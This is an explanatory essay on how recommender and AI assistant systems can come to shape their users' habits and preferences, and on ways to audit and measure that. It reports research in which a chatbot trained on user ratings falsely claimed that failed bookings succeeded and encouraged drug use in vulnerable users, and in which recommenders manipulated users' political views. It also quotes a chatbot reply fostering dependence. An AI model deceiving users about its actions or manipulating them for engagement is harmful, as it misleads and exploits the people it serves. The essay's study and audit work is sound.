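The term before the plus sign is the gain from suiting the user as they are now. The rest is the gain from changing them. This second part is the product of how much the future counts, how much the score depends on the user's state, and how much the action alters that state, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. Otherwise the system has an incentive to change the user. The formula doesn't distinguish teaching someone to cook from training them to open an app at six, since both can raise later scores.

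Suppose one suggestion has a 50% chance of a reply today and leaves tomorrow's chance at 50%. Another has only a 40% chance today but raises tomorrow's chance to 70%. A short-horizon system picks the first. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the second 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.03, so a long-horizon system picks the second, which is less likely to get a reply today but makes the user more responsive tomorrow.

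A short-horizon system never makes that sacrifice because it has no incentive to change the user, but its actions still change them. Like the assistant that kept suggesting one brand of coffee, it keeps showing the user's current favourite, and if people come to like what they see often, that preference grows stronger. Its repeated suggestions can also build habits.

### A retention test that selects for habit

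In this invented example, the team behind a cooking assistant tries two daily messages on two large groups of new users. Prompt A suggests an unusual recipe at a different time each day. Prompt B asks what's for dinner at half past five every day. The last two rows of the table show a breakdown of the day 28 result that the team cannot see.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who open the assistant on day 1 | 30% | 20% |
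| Users who open it on day 28 | 10% | 18% |
| Day 28, out of interest in the message | 10% | 8% |
| Day 28, out of habit | 0% | 10% |

The team would have kept prompt A if it had judged by the first day, but it has learned to distrust novelty, so it waits four weeks and keeps prompt B. A would have won on day 28 as well if only users' interest had mattered. B wins because half past five has become a cue for a tenth of its users. Nobody on the team set out to build a habit, and they may sincerely believe they chose the more useful message.

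Waiting longer makes the problem worse, because a one-week test would give habits little time to affect the result. On the median curve that Lally and colleagues fitted, someone who repeats an action every day makes about 25% of their eventual gain in habit strength in 7 days and about 70% in 28. Companies have good reasons to prefer longer tests, which penalise messages that attract attention once and then annoy people, but they also favour messages that form habits. If the team then tests five variations on prompt B and keeps the one with the best retention, it selects for habit formation again.

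Real data would not include the last two rows. Many people decide what to cook at half past five, so prompt B might also be more helpful, and retention figures would look the same whether users returned out of habit or because the prompt helped them. If an analyst separated the two effects and the team still kept B because of the habit, the shaping would no longer be incidental, even though the product had not changed.

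### Research on systems that change their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this kind of selection in software. In one test, a learning program chose each round whether to give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. The researchers set it to maximise only the current round's score, so it should never have given up the half point. Simple programs almost always behaved as expected.

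The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Programs that happened to accept a lower score now had higher scores later, so they survived and were copied. In large populations, the programs often ended up making this trade, even though each was still learning only from its current score. The retention test selects messages in the same way, so the team keeps those that have changed their users.

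Krueger and colleagues also found that a short horizon can fail even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, one common learning method, set to ignore the future, still gave up immediate reward for later reward 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its actions, so this choice usually followed an earlier one like it, and the method wrongly credited the current choice with the reward from the earlier one.

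In their simulated news service, showing an article increased people's interest in its topic, and people used the service more or less depending on how well the top article suited them. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, which matters when reading retention figures because average engagement can rise when less interested people leave. The researchers tried moving the programs between groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

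*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommenders that plan ahead using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. It defines user tampering as influencing people's opinions to earn more engagement later. In the paper's terms, tampering is learnable if changing the user would raise the system's reward. A system exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations could not change anyone.

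Their simulation had five invented users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that offered each of them 30 political articles. Seeing articles from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on their own side's, an effect the researchers simplified from studies of social media. With a left-wing user, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer the user's views. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked, but which made the user more likely to click on left-wing ones afterwards. It tampered with every user except the centrist.

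In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict such changes before a company releases a recommender. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to estimate how the same people's preferences would develop under a different recommender. They also asked how much people would have valued their choices if the recommender had not changed their preferences. The table gives the results from their simulation, where higher scores mean that the items better suited the preferences in that row.

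| Preferences used to judge the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best by the usual measure, but the items people chose under it had almost no value by their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender moved people in the same direction, but less far. When Carroll and colleagues penalised the long-horizon system for changing preferences, it did much better on the other two measures. Engagement fell by about 30%, a loss they describe as slight but few companies would accept voluntarily.

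Random recommendations are also a debatable stand-in for a person's natural development. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps the idea of a baseline but allows different ones, since the suitable comparison depends on a person's culture and stage of development. It proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from the baseline, with the shifts added up over a set period. Because preferences are hard to observe, it suggests researchers could instead compare what people do when they face the same decision.

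Training on user approval can be enough to teach a language model to exploit people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes training a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, because users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else.

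The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test results but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained with reinforcement learning on users' actual reactions instead of a model's predictions of them. The recommender's developers argue that real feedback reflects real preferences and is harder for the system to game. In live tests, the version trained on real feedback raised time in the app by 0.299% and watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.269% and 0.537% for the version trained on predictions. Using real feedback does stop a system from exploiting errors in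 a predictive model. But Williams and colleagues show that a system can also exploit the users who give the feedback, and one cannot tell from longer watch time whether that has happened.

More consumption does not always mean people are better off. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a mathematical study of how recommendations shift opinions, finds conditions under which a user prefers a recommender that adapts to them, even though they consume less with it.

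Most of these studies are limited because they simulated their users. In the news service, the political simulation and Carroll's experiment, the researchers programmed the users' preferences to change, and Williams and colleagues used another language model to play the users. The studies establish that ordinary training methods will produce systems that exploit a weakness in users if there is one. Measuring how easily real people change requires experiments on real users.

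### What to ask the company for

An auditor with access to a company's records can look for the conditions that the research identifies.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Training objective | Whether return visits, session length or time in the app earn reward, and over how many days |
| Reasons for choosing each stand-in | Whether the team picked a signal because it predicts retention |
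| Rules for launching a change | Which measures can approve a change, and whether complaints, muted notifications or regret can block one |
| Test lengths | Whether the team chose between versions after a day, a week or several months |
| Rejected versions | Whether the team dropped versions that users rated higher but returned to less often |
| Notification settings | Who chooses the time, and what happens when a user ignores several messages |
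| Studies of long-term users | Whether anyone measured habit, and what the team did with the result |

The versions a company rejected may be the most informative. A company can sincerely say it aims to help people, but that aim conflicts with retaining users only when one version helps more and another retains more. Its choices in those cases show which aim took priority. If a company never measured helpfulness separately, it would have no record of such cases, which would also be useful to know.

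The rules for releasing updates deserve attention even when the training objective looks harmless. The developers of the assistant trained on "Love" reactions checked ten past updates and found a correlation of 0.95 between their model's predictions and live users' reactions. They concluded that they could use the predicted score to help decide which updates to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. An auditor would want to know how often the developers had followed those checks over the score.

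Outsiders can learn some things without the company's help. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 volunteers, and collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. In the model's terms, they varied a(t) themselves and observed the response. They measured Google's immediate influence on clicks, not lasting changes in the people who clicked. An extension that kept each person's arrangement the same for several weeks could begin to study those changes.

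### Simulated users and repeated choices

Records show what a company rewards, but the software may have learned something nobody wrote down. An auditor can look for this by running simulated users through many sessions. Each user needs a daily routine, tastes, a budget and a rule for responding to messages. A company can cover three months in an afternoon by advancing the clock in a test version of its product, but an outsider with ordinary accounts has to wait the full three months.

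It helps to run the test on two kinds of simulated user. The first kind keep the same tastes and habits however the assistant treats them, so any narrowing of its suggestions comes from the assistant alone. The second kind can form habits, and repeated prompts at the same time of day gradually lead them to open the app on their own. If the company can also retrain the system on each kind of user, the auditor can apply the definition Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed, under which a system that behaves differently because its users can change is exploiting that fact.

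The simulated population has to include unusual people. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of 50 has only a 64% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 150 raises the chance to 95%, but one vulnerable user is too few to reveal a pattern. An auditor would do better to simulate many vulnerable users deliberately and report their results separately, because an average across all users would hide them.

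Companies are already building more detailed simulated users, though not for audits. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses simulated users to train a recommender. A language model predicts from a person's history how they would respond to a new item, including likes and comments, then adds the predicted response to the history and continues. A company that can simulate its users well enough to raise their engagement could use the same simulation to check how a new version would affect them over time. However, the simulation covers only users' responses and leaves out changes in the supply of content and other platform-wide effects.

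A repeated-choice test checks whether a shopping or booking agent ever offers an alternative. The auditor gives the agent the same task every week, such as buying breakfast for a family of four, and accepts whatever it proposes. After ten weeks, a cheaper product that better fits the family's stated needs becomes available. The auditor records whether the agent mentions it, how long that takes, and whether the agent ever asks if the family still wants the usual order.

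The auditor should give the same task in the same week to a new account with the same stated needs and no purchase history. If the new account gets the better product and the old one gets the usual cereal, the agent is putting the family's past behaviour ahead of their needs. If neither account gets it, the agent may be poor at finding products. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor should run many pairs. An agent that offers no alternative in 20 independent attempts could still offer one up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

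A family may want the same breakfast every week and dislike being asked about it. The test therefore needs some simulated families who have said they want no changes, and an agent that pesters them should also lose marks.

### Benchmarks of engagement-seeking

Benchmarks, which give many models the same prompts and score the replies, are much cheaper than any of these tests. Several now test for behaviour that could keep people using a chatbot. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such category of manipulation as output that steers people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction".

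*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and used other language models to judge the replies. One kind, user retention, was defined as trying to create a sense of friendship with the user. It appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. All of these models are now old. The category is also an imperfect measure of habit formation, because offering friendship may not bring anyone back, and a plain shopping agent could build a strong habit while scoring zero. Each test consisted of a single reply to a prompt designed to provoke the behaviour, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users meet it.

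*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models reply to 969 opening messages drawn from real ChatGPT conversations. People wrote 322 of these messages, and language models rewrote the other 647 from real ones. It checks the replies against nine requirements, one of which forbids engagement hooks, such as cliffhangers and encouragement to return that go beyond what the user asked for. Across 26 models, the share of failed checks ranged from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later. GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both are more capable than Grok-4.7 on general tests. In 229 longer conversations that the researchers kept private, Grok-4.7 again did best but failed 20.1% of checks.

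These are overall rates, and hooks are only a part of them, so a model could improve its score without using fewer hooks. The most common failures were not disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, presenting it as a replacement for human relationships, and flattery. Huang and colleagues also selected messages that had already led at least one model to break a requirement, so the rates are higher than they would be in everyday use. Their wider design code covers excessive notifications, intermittent rewards and support for users' time limits, which may be its most important items for habit. The benchmark leaves these out because nobody can judge them from a single reply.

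*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play four users who grew more attached to a chatbot or more dependent on it over up to 12 exchanges. When pressed to take over a user's decisions, one Grok model replied: "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Across 800 conversations with eight models, average scores for encouraging attachment or dependence ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok, on a scale from 0 to 3.

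A second AI judge ranked the models in *CoMPASS* in almost the same order as the first but disagreed about the size of the differences. The first judge gave the worst model about seven times the score of the best, and the second gave it 2.4 times. The researchers also ran 24 comparisons to see whether a particular kind of pressure made a model worse. The first judge's scores showed a statistically significant increase in 22 of them and the second's in 12, and in seven the judges disagreed about whether the pressure made the model better or worse. The paper's rankings are therefore more trustworthy than its scores. Its measures of dependency are among the least reliable, because the judges agreed poorly on two of their three components.

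Grok came last in one of these benchmarks and first in the other, mostly because the researchers tested different versions. A result for one release is weak evidence about the next. Twelve exchanges in one sitting also differ from using an assistant every morning for three months, even though the model playing the user could write as if time had passed between messages.

A benchmark usually tests a model alone, while people use it inside a product that has its own instructions, memory, notifications and permissions. Wang and colleagues found in their study of agent failures that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how a company sets it up. A model with an excellent benchmark score could still run inside a grocery app that sends a message at six every Sunday and fills the cart with last month's order.

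## Measuring how strong a habit is

An app can send the same message every Sunday for a year without its users forming a habit. To check for one, researchers either ask people how automatic an action feels or search usage logs for actions they can predict from a person's circumstances. Questionnaires are better for measuring automaticity, because a log records that someone opened an app but not whether they thought about it first. Logs are better for studying timing, because they can cover thousands of people for years without relying on anyone's memory.

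### Asking people

The most popular questionnaire is the Self-Report Habit Index, which Verplanken and Orbell published in 2003. People rate their agreement with 12 statements about one behaviour, and the researcher averages the ratings. Some statements are about how automatic the behaviour is, some are about how often the person does it, and one is about whether it is typical of them.

In *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012) cut the index to four statements. They wanted to make it less tiring for participants, who in one weight-loss trial had been asked to rate 504 items in total. They also objected to the statements about frequency, because including frequency in a habit score tends to make the score correlate with frequent behaviour.

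Seven psychologists judged what each statement measured, and the researchers kept the four most confidently linked to automaticity. These describe the behaviour as something "I do automatically", "I do without thinking" or "I start doing before I realize I'm doing it", or as something the person does without having to consciously remember it. In the studies that Gardner and colleagues reanalysed, people who scored higher on these four statements performed the behaviour more often. There was also evidence that their intentions predicted their behaviour less well, as one would expect if habit sometimes overrides intention.

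Each set of questions should name one behaviour and, if possible, its cue. The questions in one of the datasets were about drinking alcohol "with the evening meal", not about drinking in general. For a parent who uses a grocery assistant, approving the order on Sunday evening and buying the usual cereal would need separate sets of questions.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Age differences in routine formation*, a study of pill-taking, used sliders from 0 to 100. *Habit-formation strategies enhance long-term outcomes of a self-compassionate touch micropractice* used a scale from 1 to 9 and treated 5 as a moderate habit. *Occupational Physical Activity Habits of UK Office Workers* used a scale from 1 to 5 and treated the midpoint as showing neither a habit nor the lack of one. Someone who is neutral on all four statements would have a moderate habit in the second study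 and no clear result in the third. It is safer to compare people who answered the same version, or one person's answers over time.

### Why people misjudge their habits

*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* repeats the common criticism that these scales rely on people's insight into behaviour that is supposed to happen without much awareness. People may forget habitual actions or assume afterwards that they chose them.

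People misjudge how much they use technology. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.38 between the media use people reported and the use their devices logged, so reported use would account for about 14% of the variation in logged use. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compared 52 people's beliefs about their chatbot use with their donated chat histories. The participants underestimated how often they had asked a chatbot to judge or decide personal questions for them, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis.

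These findings concern the amount and type of use, and a person could misjudge both and still be right that they open the app without thinking. The automaticity statements also cover only symptoms of habit, such as starting before one realises it, so people can answer them without knowing what causes their behaviour. When researchers asked people to think aloud while answering the longer index, about 10% of responses showed problems, according to Buyalskaya and colleagues. Some evidence also suggests that scores correlate with habitual responding in laboratory tasks, though psychologists dispute what those tasks measure.

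### Predicting behaviour from context

*What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), by Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues, used over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of handwashing in hospitals instead of self-reports. The gym records came from members' check-ins at an American chain, and the hospital records came from radio badges that registered whether staff cleaned their hands on entering and leaving patients' rooms.

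The researchers reasoned that if a habit links a situation to an action, then the situation should predict the action better as the habit forms. Buyalskaya (2021), in *Investigating Drivers of Repeated Behaviors in Field Data*, a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the study, sets out the steps:

1. List every occasion on which a person could have acted, whether they did, and the circumstances. For the gym, each day was an occasion, and the circumstances included the day of the week, the month, the days since the last visit and the current run of visits.
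2. Fit a separate model to each person's record.
3. Test the model on the roughly 15% of occasions held back from the fitting.
4. Repeat the process on the person's first two weeks, first four weeks, first six weeks and so on, and see whether the predictions improve.

The model in the second step is

P(visit on day t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …))

Each x is one of the circumstances on that day, and each β is its weight for that person. The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero and leaves a short list of stronger ones.

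The score in the third step is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher predicted chance of a visit to a randomly chosen day with a visit than to a randomly chosen day without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Each period in the fourth step includes all the earlier weeks, so the score lags behind the person's current behaviour. The researchers treat the score as a running average and work backwards to find the average for only the newest weeks. If the score is 0.60 after two weeks and 0.70 after four, then weeks three and four averaged (4 × 0.70 − 2 × 0.60) / 2 = 0.80. They then fit a curve that levels off, as Lally and colleagues did for questionnaire scores, and use the same threshold, counting the habit as formed at 95% of the plateau.

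The target of 95% of the plateau is easier to reach with an AUC, which starts near 0.5 instead of near zero. If someone's AUC rises from 0.5 to a plateau of 0.8, the target is 0.76, which is only 87% of the way up. With the median values from Lally's study, the target is 94% of the way up.

### Months for the gym, weeks for handwashing

The published paper reports that a gym habit typically takes months to form and a handwashing habit takes weeks. Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* gives averages of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing. The thesis's figures are more detailed and differ slightly because they come from the earlier version.

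| | Gym visits | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 30,110 | 3,124 |
| Mean AUC on held-back occasions | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| People whose scores fitted the curve well | 45% | 33% |
| Median time to 95% of the plateau | 211 days | 14 shifts |
| Range for the middle half of people | 85 to 597 days | 5 to 37 shifts |
| Median time to 90% of the plateau | 127 days | 8 shifts |
| Median time to 98% of the plateau | 321 days | 22 shifts |

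The times apply only to the minority whose scores fitted the curve. They also depend on the chosen threshold, since raising it from 90% to 98% more than doubles both medians.

Handwashing may become a habit sooner than going to the gym because it is simpler. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people rated exercise the most complex of 25 behaviours and handwashing among the simplest. But hospital staff also get much more practice: on the thesis's averages, they wash their hands more than 300 times in 14 shifts, while a gym member makes about 40 visits in 211 days. The gym habit therefore forms in fewer repetitions. Some staff may also have had the handwashing habit before the badges were introduced, which would make it look quicker to learn than it is.

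The published paper also found that members whose attendance was more predictable responded less to a programme designed to increase gym visits. The programme offered reminders and rewards, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Machine Learning Reveals About Forming a Healthy Habit*. In that article, Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, says people who have reached the habitual state are harder to push off course.

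However, this comparison was between different people, and predictable members may differ from the rest in other ways. Someone whose job leaves only Tuesday and Thursday evenings free would be easy to predict and unable to add a visit, whatever the reward. The researchers also compared each person's behaviour before and after the estimated date their habit formed. If habit makes people less sensitive to rewards, unusually good or bad weather should have affected their gym visits less after that date, but the researchers found no such difference. A similar test of handwashing at the end of a shift also found no difference. The response to the programme is therefore only suggestive evidence that predictability reflects habit.

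### Two users of one assistant

The thesis shows the calendars of two gym members for March 2018. One went on ten days and the other on nine, but the first had an AUC of about 0.95 and the second 0.55. An assistant's logs could show the same contrast.

A daily record would not work for an assistant that people open every day, because there would be no days without use to compare. Buyalskaya and colleagues left out members who attended on more than 90% of days, since the method predicts poorly when one outcome is so common. Dividing the day into shorter periods solves this problem.

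In an invented example, Ana and Ben each open an assistant seven times a week for ten weeks, never more than once in a morning, afternoon or evening. Ten weeks contain 210 of these periods. Both are at home every morning.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mornings at home when they opened it | 63 of 70 | 24 of 70 |
| Other periods when they opened it | 7 of 140 | 46 of 140 |
| Total periods with use | 70 | 70 |
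| AUC, using only "morning at home" | 0.93 | 0.51 |

With a single yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of the share of periods with use and the share of periods without use that the predictor classifies correctly. For Ana, 90% of the periods with use were mornings at home, and 95% of the periods without use were not, so her AUC is 0.93. For simplicity, this calculation holds out no data for testing.

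Ana's use is closely tied to a time and place, so she may well have a habit. But she might instead decide each morning to check the traffic before driving to work. The log cannot distinguish between the two. If her score had climbed from 0.6 in the first fortnight, that would show a routine developing, but not whether she now follows it without thinking. Her answers to the four automaticity statements could help determine that.

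Ben's score rules out a strong link between his use and mornings at home, but he may still have a habit with a cue the log doesn't record, such as boredom or getting stuck on a problem. If he reaches for the assistant whenever a question occurs to him, his habit could be stronger than Ana's, even though the times he uses it would still look random.

### How logs mislead

Heavy use doesn't prove that a habit is strong. In the thesis, people who acted more often were no more predictable, with correlations between frequency and AUC of −0.11 for gym visits and −0.06 for handwashing. A high AUC doesn't prove that a habit is strong either. The time since the last visit was the most important predictor of gym attendance, and for 76% of members a longer gap made a visit less likely. Someone who goes often for three months and then quits produces this pattern, and a model can predict much of their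 record just from the fact that they have stopped.

A model may also predict behavior well without measuring habit. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* tested models for predicting whether people would brush their teeth the next day. A model that calculated habit strength predicted better than one based on survey answers, but no better than one based on simple summaries of past brushing.

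A work schedule can be mistaken for a habit cue. If Ana's team meets at nine and she asks the assistant to summarize the agenda beforehand, her use will be regular because her meetings are. An analyst can add her working hours to the model and check whether time and place still improve the predictions. If she keeps opening the assistant at the same time on holiday, the meeting cannot be the whole explanation. If she stops, she may have had no reason to open it, or a habit may have lost its cue, and it takes an experiment to tell which.

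Even when the model selects time or place, it may select the wrong one. Buyalskaya and colleagues warn that when two circumstances nearly always occur together, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. If Ana is always in the kitchen at seven, the model might keep the hour and drop the kitchen, although the kitchen is her cue.

An agentic assistant, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, can log events that the user did not start. Suppose Ben schedules a news digest for every morning and the log counts each run as use. His score would rise from 0.51 to 0.80, even though he opens the assistant no more regularly than before. The log should therefore record whether the user, a notification or a standing instruction started each event. The analyst should remove events the software ran by itself and analyse replies to notifications separately, because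 the company chose when to send the notifications.

A simpler measure may be enough when researchers only need to know whether someone keeps regular hours. *Identifying Common Patterns in the Time of Day of Mindfulness Meditation* used measures including the variance and entropy of people's session times to predict later use of a meditation app. Both rise as the times become more scattered. They are easier to explain to users than a separate model for each person, but they miss cues that don't follow the clock.

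### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough to show a habit can also show when someone wakes, when their home is empty and when they are ill. The gym members had agreed to share their information with researchers, and the review boards did not require further consent because the records no longer identified anyone. That reasoning is harder to apply to conversations with an assistant.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed complete account exports from 36 undergraduates, who were each paid $10. Each row contained a user identifier unrelated to the student's real one, a conversation title, a creation time, the student's text and the reply. The researchers still had to remove identifying details, because people reveal a lot in what they type. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their histories under European data protection law and donated them with informed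 consent.

People who donate their data choose whether to take part, but they hand over much more than a habit study needs. The study could discard the text and keep the timestamps. Researchers would also need to know where the person was and whether a notification came first, and the student exports recorded neither. The company may have both, in which case it can measure its users' habits more accurately and easily than an outsider can.

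### Feeling dependent

Researchers can also ask people whether they feel dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. They asked participants whether they felt dependent on chatbots, how they used them, and how far they agreed with items from existing scales of AI dependence. Seventy-four described themselves as dependent.

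Frequency of use correlated fairly well with these descriptions (0.53). People who described themselves as dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the other participants typically used one several times a week. Session length did not differ significantly between the groups, though Milton and colleagues used strict criteria that could have hidden a modest difference.

The dependence scales gave a more confusing result, because even the people who called themselves dependent disagreed with the items on average. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, compared with 1 for everyone else. Both groups' median answer was the lowest possible on the items about being emotionally dependent and being unable to bear losing access.

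Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not match young people's experience of dependence. The mismatch is mainly in how strongly people agree with the items. The scales still rank people in roughly the right order, since several items correlated with self-described dependence at between 0.39 and 0.50, not far below the correlation for frequency of use. But a researcher who counted people as dependent only if they agreed with the items would miss most of those who feel dependent. Many items describe distress, while participants talked more about turning to a chatbot first, saving effort and handing over decisions.

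Feeling dependent is also different from having a habit. One participant said that AI was the first thing that came to mind when they had a question, which sounds like a habit Ben might have, with a question as its cue. Others had deliberately handed over schoolwork to AI to get better grades. Either kind of user could feel dependent and use a chatbot several times a day, but only the first description suggests automaticity. Participants who feel dependent may also overestimate how often they use chatbots, which would inflate the correlation between dependence and frequency, and the study has no logs to check their estimates against.

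## Testing for habit by experiment

Ana's log showed that she opens her assistant at home nearly every morning, but not whether she does it out of habit or to check the traffic. Researchers can learn more by changing how much people use a product. They interrupt use for a while, restore it, and see how quickly people return to their old level. In a deactivation experiment, they pick existing users to go without the product. They pick them at random because people who give up a product on their own usually differ from people who keep using it.

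If use stays lower after the interruption and recovers over several weeks, recent use was probably helping to sustain the use that followed. Economists call this habit formation, regardless of the mechanism. If use never fully recovers, people may have found something they prefer, as some London commuters did.

An immediate return is harder to interpret. Recent use may have no effect on present use, or the habit may have been too strong for a short break to weaken and resumed as soon as its cues came back. Most of the commuters went straight back to their old routes after the two-day strike. The test therefore shows whether people's present use depends on their recent use, which is only indirect evidence of automaticity.

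### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran such a test on phone use between March and July 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

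The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This is about $2.50 for each hour saved. They announced the offer three weeks before it began to see whether people would prepare for it.

| Three-week period | Effect of the payment on daily use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| While the payment was on offer | 56 minutes less | 50 to 62 |
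| First period afterwards | 19 minutes less | 14 to 25 |
| Second period afterwards | 12 minutes less | 7 to 18 |

About a third of the effect remained in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and about a fifth in the three weeks after that. Participants did not noticeably switch to other phone apps while they were being paid, and they estimated also spending 8 fewer minutes a day on the same services on other devices. They reported less frequent mindless phone use, the experiment's closest measure of automaticity.

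Separately, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Using it was optional, but in the final weeks 78% of this group still had limits tight enough to restrict them. Over 12 weeks, the tool cut use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as evidence of self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Someone can have a self-control problem without a habit, or have a habit they are happy with.

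### Foreseeing a habit without acting on it

Before the payment began, the participants predicted that it would cut their use of the apps by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56. They also correctly predicted that they would still be using the apps less after it ended.

Someone who acted on this forecast would have started cutting back early, because a weaker habit would have made it easier to reduce their use once they were being paid to. Allcott and colleagues calculate that a fully forward-looking person would have used the apps 16 minutes a day less before the payment began. In the second half of the waiting period, participants used them 2 minutes a day less, which was not significantly different from zero. The average reduction over the whole waiting period was 5 minutes a day, but most of it came just after the announcement, when preparing would have been least useful.

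The researchers attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to choose as though present tastes will last. Participants knew that using the apps now would make them want the apps more later, but took only about 10% of that effect into account when deciding. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from zero to about 40%. If people treat AI assistants the same way, a user could accurately predict that a morning digest will become a habit and still do nothing to prevent it.

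### The habit-stock model

Economists often represent habit as a stock, a running total of past use that fades over time and raises present demand. Allcott and colleagues use this version:

s(t+1) = ρ·(s(t) + x(t))

Here x(t) is daily use in period t, s(t) is the habit stock at the start of that period, and ρ is the share that survives into the next period. Each period lasts three weeks. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

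s(t+1) = ρ·x(t) + ρ²·x(t−1) + ρ³·x(t−2) + …

so older use counts for less. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, use depends on the stock as follows:

x(t) = b + λ·s(t)

The term b covers everything else that affects use, such as price and temptation, and λ is the extra use that each unit of stock produces.

The three payment effects are enough to calculate ρ and λ. During the paid period, use fell by 56 minutes, so the stock at the start of the next period was lower by 56ρ. The lower stock reduced use by 56λρ. The measured reduction was 19 minutes, so λρ = 19/56, or about 0.34.

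By the second period after the payment, the stock was lower for two reasons. People had used the apps 19 minutes less in the period just ended, and some of the effect of the paid period remained:

12 = λρ·19 + λρ²·56

Since 56λρ is 19, the last term equals 19ρ. Dividing both sides by 19 gives

12/19 = λρ + ρ = 19/56 + ρ

ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.29

The paper gets 0.299 from unrounded data, and dividing 0.34 by that gives a λ of about 1.15. About 30% of the habit stock therefore survives each three-week period.

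The model also predicts what happens if something changes use permanently. When use is steady, the stock is steady too, so s = ρ·(s + x), which rearranges to s = ρx/(1 − ρ). Substituting this into the equation for use gives

x = b / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ))

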